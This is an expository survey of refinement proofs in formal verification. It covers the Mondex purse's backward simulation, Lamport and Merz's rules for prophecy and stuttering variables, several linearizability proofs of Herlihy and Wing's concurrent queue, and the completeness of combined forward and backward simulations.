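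In the abstract model A, a payment is a single step that either transfers the money or records it as lost, and no step can create money. In the design, the receiving card requests the money, the paying card deducts it and sends it in a message, and the receiving card adds it to its balance and sends an acknowledgement. Messages can go missing, and a user can pull out a card at any moment, so the cards log failed payments.

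Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues (2008) recall in *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* that the team was confident the design refined A but could not prove it with the standard rules for Z, which covered only forward simulation. The proof matched A's payment step with the moment the paying card sends the money. That step determines whether the payment succeeds, but at that moment in the design, the message carrying the money may still arrive or be lost.

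For example, suppose a card with a balance of 10 pays 3 to a card with a balance of 5. The backward simulation links the states as follows:

| Moment | Balances in the design (payer, payee) | Linked abstract states (payer, payee, lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Before payment | 10, 5 | (10, 5, 0) |
| Money in transit | 7, 5 | (7, 8, 0) and (7, 5, 3) |
| Money received | 7, 8 | (7, 8, 0) |
| Money lost | 7, 5 | (7, 5, 3) |

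If the money arrives, the proof works back to (7, 8, 0), and if it goes missing, to (7, 5, 3). When several payments are in transit, the relation allows any subset of them to fail. The finalisation counts all money still in transit as lost, so some linked abstract state always gives the same final balances as the design.

The team had no backward rules for Z that it could use. *Derivation of Z Refinement Proof Rules* (Cooper, Stepney and Woodcock, 2002) derives both forward and backward rules from those of He and colleagues, in a derivation of 80 pages. It uses the non-blocking reading and allows for inputs and outputs.

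The team also needed an intermediate model. A backward proof has to exclude impossible states explicitly, and the invariants needed for this involved several cards at once. The design described each card separately, so the team could not state these invariants there. They put the invariants in the intermediate model, used backward simulation to prove that this model refined A, and then used forward simulation to prove that the design refined the intermediate model.

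The proof that Mondex met its specification was done by hand and took more than 200 pages. It exposed a security flaw in one of the minor protocols, which the developers corrected. Mondex became the first product to receive an E6 certificate. Schellhorn reports in *ASM Refinement Preserving Invariants* that several groups later verified the published version with theorem provers.

*Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues, 2007) gives a forward simulation for Mondex, which people had long thought impossible. Until then, Mondex had seemed to refute some researchers' claim that backward rules have no practical importance. The simulation matches A's successful payment with the arrival of the money, and its failed payment with the moment when the second of the two cards logs the failure. While the money is in transit, the abstract state is still (10, 5, 0), so the proof requires no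 prediction of the outcome. The simulation relation is even a function from the states of the intermediate model to those of A.

Neither proof handles every balance enquiry during a payment. In the backward proof, the receiving card may have 8 in A while the real card shows 5. In the forward proof, the paying card has 10 in A while the real card shows 7. The original team had proposed that a balance enquiry should cancel any payment in progress, but the customer rejected the change as too expensive.

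## Rules for writing prophecy and stuttering variables

Lamport and Merz replaced the original prophecy variables because reasoning backwards from the future had proved too hard in realistic examples. Abadi had suggested ways to make it easier in *The Prophecy of Undo* (2015), but Lamport and Merz found these hard to understand and published their own rules in 2017.

Lamport's notation describes a system by its actions, and the new kind of prophecy variable predicts which of a set of actions will happen next. If each action sends a different message, for example, the variable predicts the next message. The prover can then reason forwards. The variable takes a value, keeps it while actions outside the set happen, and then permits only the action it predicted.

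### One prediction at a time

Suppose Π is a set of labels and C has an action aᵢ for each label i in Π. To add a variable p that predicts which of these actions happens next, Lamport and Merz change C as follows:

1. Initially, p may be any element of Π.
2. The action aᵢ becomes aᵢ ∧ (p = i) ∧ (p′ ∈ Π). It can happen only if p predicts it, and it sets p to any element of Π.
3. Every other action b becomes b ∧ (p′ = p), so it leaves the prediction alone.

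In their example, A is the averaging system that stores a count and a total, but with the inputs now internal and only *out* visible. C is the same system, except that it can also undo a pending input by setting *in* back to rdy and leaving everything else unchanged. This is a simple model of speculative execution, in which a processor starts work that it may later discard. Undoing an input has no visible effect, so C implements A.

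No refinement mapping f can prove this without an auxiliary variable. Suppose C's first input is 3. Undoing it returns C to its initial state, which f must map to A's initial state. A can reach its initial state only by stuttering, since an input sets *in* to an integer and an output raises *num*. So f must also map the state in which 3 is pending to A's initial state. But C can output 3 from that state, and A cannot produce an output before it has received an input.

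The mapping depends on whether C will undo the 3. We therefore let Π = {do, undo}, where *do* predicts an output and *undo* predicts that C will undo the input. The mapping sets A's *in* to rdy if p = undo, and otherwise to C's *in*. It leaves *num* and *sum* unchanged. In the following run, C processes 3 and −2 but undoes 7.

| State | in (C) | p | in (A) | num | sum | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
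| Start | rdy | do | rdy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 is pending | 3 | do | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first output | rdy | undo | rdy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 is pending | 7 | undo | rdy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the undo | rdy | do | rdy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 is pending | −2 | do | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the second output | rdy | do or undo | rdy | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A never receives the 7. Its arrival and its removal both map to stuttering steps, because p already equals *undo* when it arrives.

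The set Π may be infinite. In an example from the 2017 guide by Lamport and Merz, C sends integers one at a time, choosing each when it sends it. A chooses the next integer earlier, when the receiver takes the previous one, and stores it in an internal variable z. The variable p predicts the next integer, so Π is the set of all integers. The mapping sets z to p whenever no message is in transit. The original rules would forbid p because they allow only finitely many predictions in each state.

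### A sequence of predictions

Now suppose inputs can wait in a queue. In both systems, an input step adds an integer to the end of the queue, and an output step removes the first integer and includes it in the average. C can also discard the first integer without processing it.

Each waiting integer needs its own prediction, so p becomes a sequence as long as the queue. An input step appends either *do* or *undo* to p. An output step is possible only if the first prediction is *do*, and a discard only if it is *undo*. Either step removes that prediction. The mapping gives A the queue of integers whose prediction is *do*.

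Lamport and Merz illustrate the mapping with the queue 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and the predictions do, undo, undo, do, undo, for which A's queue is 3, 4. If C has not yet produced any output, it continues as follows:

| Step of C | Queue in C | Predictions | Queue in A | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first step) | 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 | do, undo, undo, do, undo | 3, 4 | 0 |
| Output, using 3 | 2, 1, 4, 7 | undo, undo, do, undo | 4 | 3 |
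| Discard 2 | 1, 4, 7 | undo, do, undo | 4 | 3 |
| Discard 1 | 4, 7 | do, undo | 4 | 3 |
| Output, using 4 | 7 | undo | empty | 7/2 |
| Discard 7 | empty | none | empty | 7/2 |

In the general rule, aᵢ becomes

aᵢ ∧ (p = ⟨ ⟩ ∨ Head(p) = i) ∧ (p′ = Tail(p)),

where Head(p) is the first element of p and Tail(p) is the rest. An empty sequence makes no prediction, so it permits every aᵢ. Any other action either leaves p unchanged or appends an arbitrary element of Π. In the 2022 version, Lamport and Merz also let p start with predictions already in it, even infinitely many, in which case the other actions can only leave it unchanged.

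### A set of predictions

If C can process or discard the waiting integers in any order, it keeps them in a set, and p becomes a function that assigns *do* or *undo* to each member. With the same numbers and predictions as before, A's set is {3, 4}. C may now output 4 before 3, or discard 7 first. Removing an integer from the set also removes its prediction.

One step can also depend on several predictions. Lamport and Merz adapt an example from Abadi in which an undo step removes any number of items at once. That step is possible only if p predicts *undo* for every item it removes. Abadi's example greatly simplifies a real system whose implementation had an undo operation that the specification lacked.

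The prover can arrange the predictions in any data structure, provided that each new prediction may take any value in Π and each action removes the predictions it fulfils. The prover must also track where predictions move. If C discards the second of five queued integers, the predictions in positions 3, 4 and 5 move to positions 2, 3 and 4. In the 2017 version, the prover supplies a function from old positions to new ones for each action.

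Some other recent methods also reason forwards, but they predict the value of a variable. The program assigns an arbitrary value to the prophecy variable and later abandons the run if the value was wrong. Lamport and Merz argue that predicting events rather than values makes it easier to organise many predictions into sequences and other structures.

### A correct prediction must always be available

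As with a history variable, adding p cannot create new visible behaviours, because the rules only add conditions to C's actions.

To ensure that no behaviour disappears, Lamport and Merz require that every behaviour of C can be turned into a behaviour of the extended system Cᵖ just by adding values of p. For a single prediction, we can find these values by looking ahead. At each point, p is the label of whichever action aᵢ happens next, or any label if none of them happens again. The rules permit this choice because each new prediction can take any value in Π.

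This argument uses the complete behaviour, so it requires neither König's lemma nor a finite set Π. However, it works only if a correct prediction exists, and none exists for Hesselink's doomsday variable when its counter moves forever.

The prover can check the requirement one step at a time. Whenever C can take a step from a reachable state, some possible value of p must permit that step. In the example with messages, if Π contained only the numbers from 0 to 9, no prediction would permit C to send 12, so the check would fail.

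### Predictions that cannot come true

Not every prediction has to be possible, as the earlier example of a number x with the predictions "go" and "stop" showed. Lamport and Merz obtain the value "stop" by applying their rule to an action that can never happen. The formula x′ = x + 1 is equivalent to (x′ = x + 1) ∨ false, so we can label the first alternative "go" and the second "stop". The steps of the extended system are then

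((p = go) ∧ (x′ = x + 1) ∧ (p′ ∈ {go, stop})) ∨ ((p = stop) ∧ false ∧ (p′ ∈ {go, stop})).

With states written as (x, p), a behaviour may begin (0, go), (1, go), (2, stop). After that, x stays at 2 forever, which the original system also allows.

Lamport and Merz suggest that readers who find this puzzling may be confusing the action "false" with the specification "false". No behaviour satisfies the specification "false", but a system whose only action is "false" still allows behaviours, though only those in which nothing ever changes.

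If C must keep increasing x forever, no complete behaviour of Cᵖ begins with this run, although the step rules permit it. A specification is *machine closed* if its liveness requirements never rule out a finite run that its step rules permit. Cᵖ is therefore not machine closed, although C is.

A specification that is not machine closed is harmless in a proof, but Lamport and Merz advise against ever using one to describe how a system works. An implementer could not tell from its step rules what the system may do next. History and stuttering variables preserve machine closure.

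The liveness requirement has to refer to C's original action. If it required fairness only for the extended action, it would have no effect once p became "stop", because that action would no longer be possible. Cᵖ could then stop at 2, which C cannot do.

### When A takes more steps than C

Suppose C is a clock that shows only the hour, and A is a clock that also counts minutes but hides them. They look the same from outside, so C implements A. But A takes 60 steps for every step of C, and condition R3 lets one step of C match at most one step of A, so C needs 59 extra steps between changes of the hour.

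Abadi and Lamport used prophecy variables to add stuttering steps as well. Lamport and Merz instead use a separate stuttering variable, s, which is normally 0. When s is positive, it counts the extra steps still to come, and only s changes during those steps.

To add K steps before an action a, the prover splits a into a condition E, which says when a is possible, and a change D, which must be possible whenever E holds. Three alternatives then replace a:

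- If s = 0 and E holds, C sets s to K and changes nothing else.
- If s > 1, C lowers s by 1 and changes nothing else.
- If s = 1, C makes the change D and sets s to 0.

All other actions have to wait until s = 0.

For the hour clock, K = 59 and E is always true. The mapping sets A's minutes to 0 when s = 0, and otherwise to 60 − s. From three o'clock, the pair (hour, s) passes through (3, 0), (3, 59), (3, 58), …, (3, 1), (4, 0). These states map to 3:00, 3:01, 3:02, …, 3:59, 4:00.

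Adding steps after an action is simpler because the action itself sets s to K, and s then counts down to 0. This would not work for a clock that starts at 0:00, because C's first step would change the hour, while A must first count through 59 minutes.

The number of extra steps can depend on the state. In an example from the 2022 paper by Lamport and Merz, one system removes the first element of a queue in a single step. The other stores the queue in an array and moves the remaining elements forward one place, one element at a time. In a proof that the first system implements the second, C is the one-step queue and A is the array. If the queue has n elements before the removal, A takes n steps, so C needs n − 1 extra steps. The following removal starts from the queue 5, 8, 6. The variable i marks the place that A will fill next, and null marks an empty place.

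| Step of C | Queue in C | s | First three places in A | i in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the removal) | 5, 8, 6 | 0 | 5, 8, 6 | 0 |
| Remove 5 | 8, 6 | 2 | 8, 8, 6 | 1 |
| Extra step | 8, 6 | 1 | 8, 6, 6 | 2 |
| Extra step | 8, 6 | 0 | 8, 6, null | 0 |

C's queue contains the right answer after the first step, but the mapping uses s to reconstruct the half-finished array.

Stuttering variables could also replace the prophecy variables in the averaging examples. C would take one extra step just before each output, and the mapping would match that step with A's input. A would then receive an integer only when C was about to process it, so no variable would have to predict what C will undo. Lamport and Merz point out that this works only because inputs are invisible in these examples. If an observer could see an input arrive, the mapping could not delay it.

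### Guarding against endless stuttering

The extra steps must end, or C's next real step will never happen. If s is a natural number that falls by 1 with each extra step, it eventually reaches 0. The variable s can also be another kind of value, such as a list of processes when each extra step has to match an action by one process and then removes that process from the list.

For the general case, Lamport and Merz let s take values from a set Σ, with a function that gives the next value at each extra step. They require that:

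1. from any value in Σ, repeatedly applying the function stays within Σ and eventually reaches a chosen last value;
2. the count always starts at a value in Σ;
3. for steps added before an action, the count can start exactly when the action is possible.

Occasionally C needs infinitely many extra steps. Suppose a server in A keeps taking internal steps to check for input that may never arrive, while C just waits. Once C stops changing, no function of its state can keep changing. Adding an infinite stuttering variable, which must change forever, solves this. The variable doesn't affect what an observer sees, because a halted system already stutters forever. Lamport and Merz think proofs are unlikely to need one.

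Another approach is to compare groups of steps directly. *Completeness of ASM Refinement* (Schellhorn, 2008) does this for abstract state machines, whose rules update functions. A group matches m steps of A with n steps of C, where either number may be 0, and the relation between the two systems has to hold only before and after each group. When m = 0, the pair of states must decrease in a well-founded order, so C cannot run forever while A takes no steps. This matters for compilers, because a compiled program should not run forever if its source program always terminates. A second order prevents an endless series of groups with n = 0.

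Larger groups can sometimes avoid the need for prediction. For the drinks machine, a group can cover a whole sale, so the relation has to link only the two idle states and not the states halfway through the sale, where forward simulation failed. If C accepts a coin and serves coffee, the prover already knows the drink when choosing A's two steps. Schellhorn notes that the standard example of this kind can be proved this way.

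### Common mistakes

Many mistakes in applying these rules remove behaviours from the extended system. The refinement mapping may then pass every check because there are fewer behaviours to match, even though the proof no longer covers all of C. Lamport and Merz recommend checking the conditions on a prophecy variable before checking the mapping, which is also a good way to find errors in the definitions. The examples below show how typical mistakes are found.

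| Mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Π lacks a value | Π contains *do* but not *undo* | Cᵖ can never undo an input, so the check for an available prediction fails |
| An action keeps a prediction that it has fulfilled | The queue is 3, 2 with predictions do, undo, and the first *do* remains after C outputs 3 | The old *do* now applies to 2, so Cᵖ cannot discard it |
| Predictions do not move with their elements | C discards 2 from the middle of 3, 2, 1, 4, 7, but the predictions stay in their old positions | A's queue changes from 3, 4 to 3, 7, which no step of A allows |
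| Fairness refers to the extended action | Cᵖ has to increase x only while p = go | Cᵖ can stop forever, so the liveness proof fails |
| The count misses its last value | The hour clock starts s at 58 and lowers it by 2 | s goes from 2 to 0 and the count starts again, so the hour never changes |
| The count starts when the action is impossible | C prepares to remove an element from an empty queue | The removal cannot happen and all other actions are waiting, so C is stuck |

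### The rules in Lamport's textbook

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* keeps this framework of history, stuttering and prophecy variables, and again moves from a single prediction to a sequence and then a set, but now introduces stuttering variables before prophecy variables. After small examples of each kind, Lamport uses all three in one realistic example, a queue that several processes share.

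In Surfing Complexity's *linearizability refinement prophecy* (2024), a blogger recalls being unable to work out how to apply prophecy variables to Herlihy and Wing's queue, even after asking Lamport at a conference in 2021. The blogger says the book describes how in detail.

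## A worked case: Herlihy and Wing's concurrent queue

When several processes share a queue, one may be adding an item while another is removing one. Items should leave a queue in the order they entered, but overlapping operations have no obvious order. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) proposed a correctness condition for such cases that has since become standard. An object is linearizable if each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its return.

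The exact definition uses histories, which are finite sequences of calls and returns. A call is pending if its return has not happened yet. To show that a history is linearizable, we add returns for some of the pending calls and delete the other pending calls. We must then find a sequential history, in which every return comes straight after its call, such that:

- each process makes the same calls and gets the same results, in the same order, as in the original history;
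- the results are correct for an ordinary queue (or whatever the object is);
- if one operation returned before the call of another, it still comes first.

Suppose one process enqueues x and another enqueues y. If the two operations overlap, either item may come out first. If the enqueue of x returns before the enqueue of y begins, a process that later dequeues alone must get x. An item may come out before its enqueue returns, because the enqueue may already have taken effect.

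Herlihy and Wing prove that a system of several objects is linearizable exactly when each object is, so we can verify the queue by itself. Linearizability is a safety property, so it does not guarantee that any operation finishes. It lets programmers reason as if operations were instantaneous, except about the probabilities of outcomes in programs that make random choices.

Lamport and Merz describe linearizability as a refinement. The internal state of the abstract system A includes an ordinary queue, with its items in a definite order. Each operation in A has a visible call, an internal step that reads or changes the queue, and a visible return. A concurrent queue C is linearizable if it implements A.

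### The algorithm

Herlihy and Wing's queue keeps its items in an infinite array whose slots all start as null. A counter, *back*, holds the number of the next free slot. Herlihy and Wing number the slots from 1, but here the numbering starts from 0, as in *Verifying linearizability* (2014), a survey of proof methods.

```
enqueue(v)
E1   i := back;  back := back + 1          (one indivisible step)
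E2   items[i] := v
E3   return

dequeue()
D1   n := back
D2   for i = 0, 1, ..., n - 1:
D3       v := items[i];  items[i] := null  (one indivisible step)
D4       if v is not null, return v
D5   go to D1
```

Line E1 reserves a slot by reading and incrementing the counter in a single step, so two processes never reserve the same slot. Line E2 fills the slot. Other processes may act between E1 and E2, so the array can have gaps.

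A dequeue first reads the number of slots that processes have reserved so far (D1). It then goes through these slots from the front (D2), swapping null into each (D3) until it finds an item, which it returns (D4). If it finds none, it starts again (D5), so a dequeue from an empty queue waits for an item.

The algorithm has no locks, so a process that stops halfway cannot delay the others. But a dequeue may keep missing items if other processes always get to them first. The queue never reuses a slot. Herlihy and Wing mention that reclaiming slots would make it more efficient, but they leave this out because it would add nothing to the proof.

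### One state with two possible futures

Process P calls enqueue(x), reserves slot 0 and pauses before writing x. Process Q then calls enqueue(y), reserves slot 1, writes y and returns. The array now has null in slot 0 and y in slot 1. Call this state s. A third process, R, is about to dequeue, and the run can continue in two ways:

- **x comes out first.** P writes x in slot 0 and returns. R then calls dequeue and finds x in slot 0.
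- **y comes out first.** P stays paused while R calls dequeue. R finds null in slot 0, goes on to slot 1 and returns y.

Both histories are linearizable because the two enqueues overlap. In state s, however, nothing has yet settled which item will come out first.

*Verifying linearizability* shows that the simplest kind of proof, which chooses one line of the code where every enqueue takes effect, works with neither E1 nor E2. If enqueues took effect at E1, x would enter the queue before y in both continuations, which is wrong for the second. If they took effect at E2, y would enter before x in the first continuation, although x comes out first.

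### Why functions and forward simulations fail

Suppose there were a forward simulation from C to A, and let A match the run up to state s. Q's enqueue has returned, so y must be in A's queue. P's enqueue may or may not have taken effect. This leaves three possibilities, written with the front of the queue on the left:

| A's queue in state s | Continuation that A cannot match |
|---|---|
| y | P writes x and R gets x, but A can only add x behind y |
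| y, x | P writes x and R gets x, but y is at the front |
| x, y | P stays paused and R gets y, but x is at the front |

Condition F2 requires A to match every continuation from whichever linked state it has reached, so no forward simulation exists. There is therefore no refinement mapping either, even after adding a history variable.

Herlihy and Wing used this argument to show that no function to single abstract queues would work. They instead mapped each state of the array to a set of queues. The set contains every ordering of the items in the array that puts u before w whenever a process wrote u before another reserved w's slot. In state s, the set contains one queue, whose only item is y. Once P has written x, the set contains both orders of x and y. The prover shows that the set is never empty and that the calls and returns so far permit every queue in it.

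### From the queue to prophecy variables

Lamport admits he and many others used to believe that any implementation of a queue had to encode an ordered queue somewhere in its state. He estimates that people had studied such implementations for at least 15 years before Herlihy and Wing found one that did not.

Herlihy and Wing write that their queue inspired Abadi and Lamport to introduce prophecy variables. Lamport remembers the order of events differently in a note on his paper with Abadi. He says that Jim Saxe's simpler example came first, and that Saxe devised a more complicated kind of refinement mapping for it. Lamport realised that a prophecy variable would make this kind of mapping unnecessary. He remembered Herlihy and Wing's queue only after that, and saw that prophecy variables could handle it too. The dates fit either account, since a first version of Herlihy and Wing's paper appeared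 in January 1987, the year before Abadi and Lamport's.

Saxe's rule also had a later life. According to Lamport, Nancy Lynch rediscovered it and used it to remove prophecy variables from refinement proofs.

### A proof with a prophecy variable

The proof below adapts one in Lamport's textbook. It has two stages, with a system M between C and A. M stores a set of items and a partial order ≺ on them. For simplicity, we assume that all items are different.

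When a process calls enqueue(w), M adds w to its set and records u ≺ w for every item u in the set whose enqueue has already returned. A dequeue may remove any item that has no item before it. In state s, M contains x and y, and neither is ordered before the other, so a dequeue may remove either one first.

**C implements M.** This stage needs a history variable but no prediction. The array looks the same after two enqueues whether or not they overlapped, but M has x ≺ y only if the enqueue of x returned before the enqueue of y began. The history variable records M's set and order, and an item leaves the set when a dequeue swaps it out of the array at D3.

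The main check is that no other item in the set comes before the one that leaves. Suppose u ≺ w, and R takes w from slot k. The enqueue of u returned before the call of enqueue(w), so u had already been stored in some earlier slot j when the enqueue of w reserved slot k. R can reach slot k only if it read *back* after that reservation, so u had been stored in slot j before R checked that slot. R did not take u, so another dequeue must have taken it first. Hence u is no longer in M's set when R takes w.

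Lamport's version of M removes an item only when the dequeue returns, which is too strict. Suppose x ≺ y, and R takes x but pauses before returning. Another process may then take y and return it first. Both C and A allow this, since the two dequeues overlap, but Lamport's version does not, because x is still in the set when y leaves. Removing items at the swap avoids the problem.

**M implements A.** The prover adds a prophecy variable, a list that predicts the order in which items will leave the queue. Each enqueue call appends one prediction, which can be any item, not just the one being added. A dequeue can remove an item only if it is first on the list, and this also removes the prediction. A correct list always exists because a prediction can be any item and there are at least as many enqueue calls as removals.

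To find A's queue, we take the longest initial part of the list that M could fulfil without any new arrivals. In this part:

1. every predicted item is in M's set;
2. no item appears twice;
3. if u ≺ w and both are in M's set, w appears only after u.

For the run with P and Q, correct predictions give the following queues:

| Event | Predictions if x leaves first | A's queue | Predictions if y leaves first | A's queue |
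|---|---|---|---|---|
| P calls enqueue(x) | x | x | y | empty |
| Q calls enqueue(y) | x, y | x, y | y, x | y, x |
| Q returns | x, y | x, y | y, x | y, x |
| R takes an item | y | y | x | x |

If y will leave first, the first prediction is y, which M cannot fulfil until Q calls enqueue(y). Until then, A's queue stays empty and P's enqueue has not taken effect. After the call, M can fulfil both predictions, and A adds y and then x. These are two separate steps of A, so the prover uses a stuttering variable to add steps after the call. In this case, x enters A's queue before P writes it to the array.

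When M removes an item, that item is both the first prediction and the front of A's queue, so A can remove it too.

The mapping must also handle wrong predictions. Suppose the predicted list contains two items that no process ever enqueues. The part that M can fulfil is then empty, but y must be in A's queue by the time Q returns. The mapping therefore uses another stuttering step to add y to the end of A's queue just before Q returns. If P returns later, the mapping adds x behind y in the same way. A second history variable records the order of these additions.

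If an enqueue returns and its item is not in the part of the predictions that M can fulfil, that part can never grow again. Every later item has to wait for that item to leave, and under the predictions it never does. Dequeues can continue only until they have used up the predictions that M can fulfil. They then wait forever, which violates no safety requirement.

Lamport reports that finding the right definition of A's queue was the hard part. It took him a few attempts to write it correctly, and he found his mistakes with a model checker, a program that searches a system's states for errors.

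Lamport and Merz use the same two-stage method for an array with one register for each writing process. A reader has to return the values that all the registers held at a single instant, but it can read only one register at a time, so it goes through the array repeatedly until two passes in a row agree. Whether a read takes effect before or after an overlapping write can depend on what other writers do later. For each read in progress, the intermediate system keeps a list of the snapshots the read could return. The prophecy variable predicts which position in the list the read will choose.

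### Other proofs of the same queue

According to *Verifying linearizability*, two formal proofs of the queue were known in 2014, besides Herlihy and Wing's own sketch. Schellhorn and colleagues used backward simulation. Their relation can link state s to all three of A's possible queues. If R later gets y, the proof works back to a queue with y at the front. If R gets x, it works back to the queue x, y. Schellhorn, Derrick and Wehrheim also showed that backward simulation is complete for linearizability, which means every linearizable object has such a proof.

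The other proof doesn't use simulation. *Aspect-oriented linearizability proofs* (2015) shows that, for a class of implementations that includes this one, a queue is linearizable exactly when it has four properties, which the prover can establish separately. One is that items never come out in the wrong order.

Later proofs returned to forward simulation but changed the abstract system. *Proving linearizability using forward simulations* (Bouajjani et al., 2017) uses a queue that keeps only a partial order of the enqueues, much like M. The simulation relation links an array to every order that satisfies certain conditions. For example, no enqueue may come after one that is still pending, and an item in a higher slot may not come before one in a lower slot. The central step is to show that no move of the algorithm excludes an order that was possible before it, so the abstract queue can keep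 the order it already has.

Khyzha and colleagues, in *Proving Linearizability Using Partial Orders (Extended Version)* (2017), instead let the order grow as the program runs. When a dequeue takes an item, they place that item's enqueue before the dequeue and before all enqueues whose items no dequeue has taken. They also place the dequeue before all dequeues still in progress. In the run above, the proof puts x and y in order only when R takes one of them.

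Jayanti and colleagues (2024) track all possible abstract states at once. After P's call, A's queue could be empty or contain x. After Q's call, there are five possibilities: empty; x; y; x, y; and y, x. When Q returns, only the three that contain y remain. If R then returns y while P is still paused, the queue is either empty or contains x. The algorithm is linearizable if at least one possible state always remains. The method is complete for linearizability and uses only forward reasoning.

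Jung and colleagues (2020) verified the queue with prophecy variables in Iris, a logic for proving statements about concurrent programs line by line. The advantage of such a proof is that others can use its result in larger proofs. Iris lets users specify an operation as *logically atomic*, so a programmer using the queue can reason about enqueue as if it were one indivisible step.

The methods treat the undecided order in state s differently, and this determines most of the work:

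| Method | What the proof holds in state s | Main task for the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy variable | One queue, which depends on the predictions | Define a suitable queue for wrong predictions as well as right ones |
| Backward simulation | Links to several queues | Find an earlier abstract state for every step and every linked later state |
| Partial order | x and y, unordered | Show that each dequeue takes an item with nothing before it |
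| All possible states | Three queues | Describe the whole collection and show that it never becomes empty |
| Separate properties | No abstract queue | Prove four statements about complete histories |

The partial-order method is probably the easiest of these for this queue, since it follows the way the algorithm works. But it also requires a proof that the partially ordered queue implements the ordinary one. That proof still has to deal with the early choice, though it can be reused for other algorithms.

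### Results from 2026

Zhang, Gregersen and Tassarotti (2026) proved in *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* that every linearizable object has a logically atomic specification in Iris, which had been an open question. This is difficult to prove because a valid order for the calls and returns so far can't always be extended to a valid order for a longer history. In state s, for example, the order "enqueue y, enqueue x" is valid, but it has to change if R later gets x.

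Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding prophecy variables that record each operation's argument and predict its result. Together, the variables predict the complete sequence of calls and returns, so a prover can choose an order that will remain valid. The researchers do this once for all linearizable objects. A prover can then establish linearizability by another method and import the result into Iris without designing a prophecy variable for each algorithm.

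They demonstrate this for three methods: separate properties, forward simulation in the style of Bouajjani and colleagues, and tracking all possible states. They use these methods to verify Herlihy and Wing's queue and the Baskets Queue, another design in which the order of operations can depend on later events. They check all their results in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a more flexible abstract object, U, so that forward simulation works for linearizable objects in general. U stores the history so far and one valid order of the operations. Whenever an operation takes effect, U may replace this order with any other that fits the history and preserves the results it has already fixed. When the sequential specification gives each operation exactly one outcome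 in every state, an object is linearizable if and only if there is a forward simulation from it to U.

In Herlihy and Wing's queue, an enqueue joins the end of the stored order when it writes its item. In the continuation where x comes out first, Q writes y before P writes x, so the order starts as "enqueue y, enqueue x". When R takes x, the proof changes the order to "enqueue x, enqueue y, dequeue x". This is allowed because the enqueues overlapped and no earlier result depended on their order. Unlike Jayanti and colleagues, the prover follows only one order at a time, but has to define how each dequeue rearranges it. Wang and colleagues checked this proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

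They also compare the queue with another linearizable implementation, the time-stamped queue. Each process keeps its items in its own pool and labels them with times, and a dequeue looks for the oldest item across the pools. A forward simulation exists from Herlihy and Wing's queue to the time-stamped queue, but not in the other direction, even with only two processes. This is because the time-stamped queue can leave the order of some items open where Herlihy and Wing's queue has already fixed it.

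## Whether a proof always exists

Only forward simulation worked for the two clocks, and only backward simulation worked for the drinks machine. For some pairs of systems, neither method works. Suppose the abstract drinks machine A still chooses the drink when it receives the coin, but now also counts its sales. Its states are (idle, n), (tea-only, n) and (coffee-only, n), where n starts at 0 and rises by one whenever the machine serves a drink. The concrete machine C still has only the states idle and paid. Customers cannot see the count, so the two machines have the same traces.

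There is no forward simulation from C to A, because A still chooses the drink too early. There is no backward simulation either, because of the count. By B1 and B2, C's idle state must be linked only to (idle, 0). C returns to idle when it serves tea, so B3 requires a state of A from which *tea* leads to (idle, 0). No such state exists, because every sale leaves the count at 1 or more.

A proof method is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it is meant for. Neither forward nor backward simulation is complete alone, but a forward simulation followed by a backward one is complete for finite traces. The combination is also complete for infinite traces under one condition.

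### An intermediate system made of traces

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if every finite trace of C is a trace of A, there is an automaton M with a forward simulation from C to M and a backward simulation from M to A. Jifeng He and colleagues had proved a similar result for data types.

The states of M are the finite traces of C, and M starts at the empty trace. If β and β*a* are both traces of C, where *a* is an external action, M can step from β to β*a* by *a*. M has no τ steps, and its state records only what an observer has seen.

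M is deterministic, because the actions so far determine its state. It is also a forest, because only one execution leads to each state. We can therefore use the relations from earlier sections for deterministic systems and for forests:

- **From C to M.** Link each state s of C to every trace that can lead C to s. F1 and F2 hold as before.
- **From M to A.** Link each trace β to every state that A can reach by an execution with trace β that has no unnecessary τ steps at the end. B2 and B3 hold as before. B1 holds because β is a trace of A, and this is the only point at which the proof uses the assumption about finite traces.

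For the drinks machines, the links begin as follows:

| State of M | Linked state of C | Linked states of A |
|---|---|---|
| empty trace | idle | (idle, 0) |
| coin | paid | (tea-only, 0), (coffee-only, 0) |
| coin, tea | idle | (idle, 1) |
| coin, tea, coin | paid | (tea-only, 1), (coffee-only, 1) |

M contains enough information to recover the count, which C lacks, but it leaves the next drink open until the customer takes it.

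Other intermediate systems would also work, such as the unfolding of C, which can be built by adding a history variable to C. A prophecy variable can replace the backward simulation that follows. So for automata, a history variable, a prophecy variable and a refinement mapping are together as powerful as the two simulations.

### What finiteness adds for infinite traces

If A has finite invisible nondeterminism, the backward simulation from M to A is image-finite, so it is sound for infinite traces too. The two simulations then prove that every trace of C, finite or infinite, is a trace of A.

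M may have infinite traces that C lacks. For example, if C starts at an arbitrary number and counts down to 0, performing *a* at each step, M can perform *a* forever. This isn't a problem, because if A has finite invisible nondeterminism and all of M's finite traces, it must have M's infinite traces too.

Without the condition on A, C may implement A although no such proof exists. Suppose C performs *b*, then chooses a number n and performs *a* n times. A does the same but chooses n before performing *b*. They have the same traces, none of them infinite. Any M with a forward simulation from C to M must have a start state m from which it can perform *b* and then *a* any number of times. A backward simulation from M to A would have to match each of these executions, working back to a start state of A linked to m. Longer executions need larger values of n, so m would be linked to infinitely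 many start states of A. Lynch and Vaandrager also give an example of this kind.

### Simulations that use sets of abstract states

The two simulations can be combined into a single relation. A forward-backward simulation links states of C to nonempty sets of states of A, such that:

- **FB1.** Every start state of C has a link to at least one set that contains only start states of A.
- **FB2.** If C can step from s to t by an action *a*, and s has a link to a set S, then t has a link to a set T such that A can reach every member of T from some member of S with the same visible effect.

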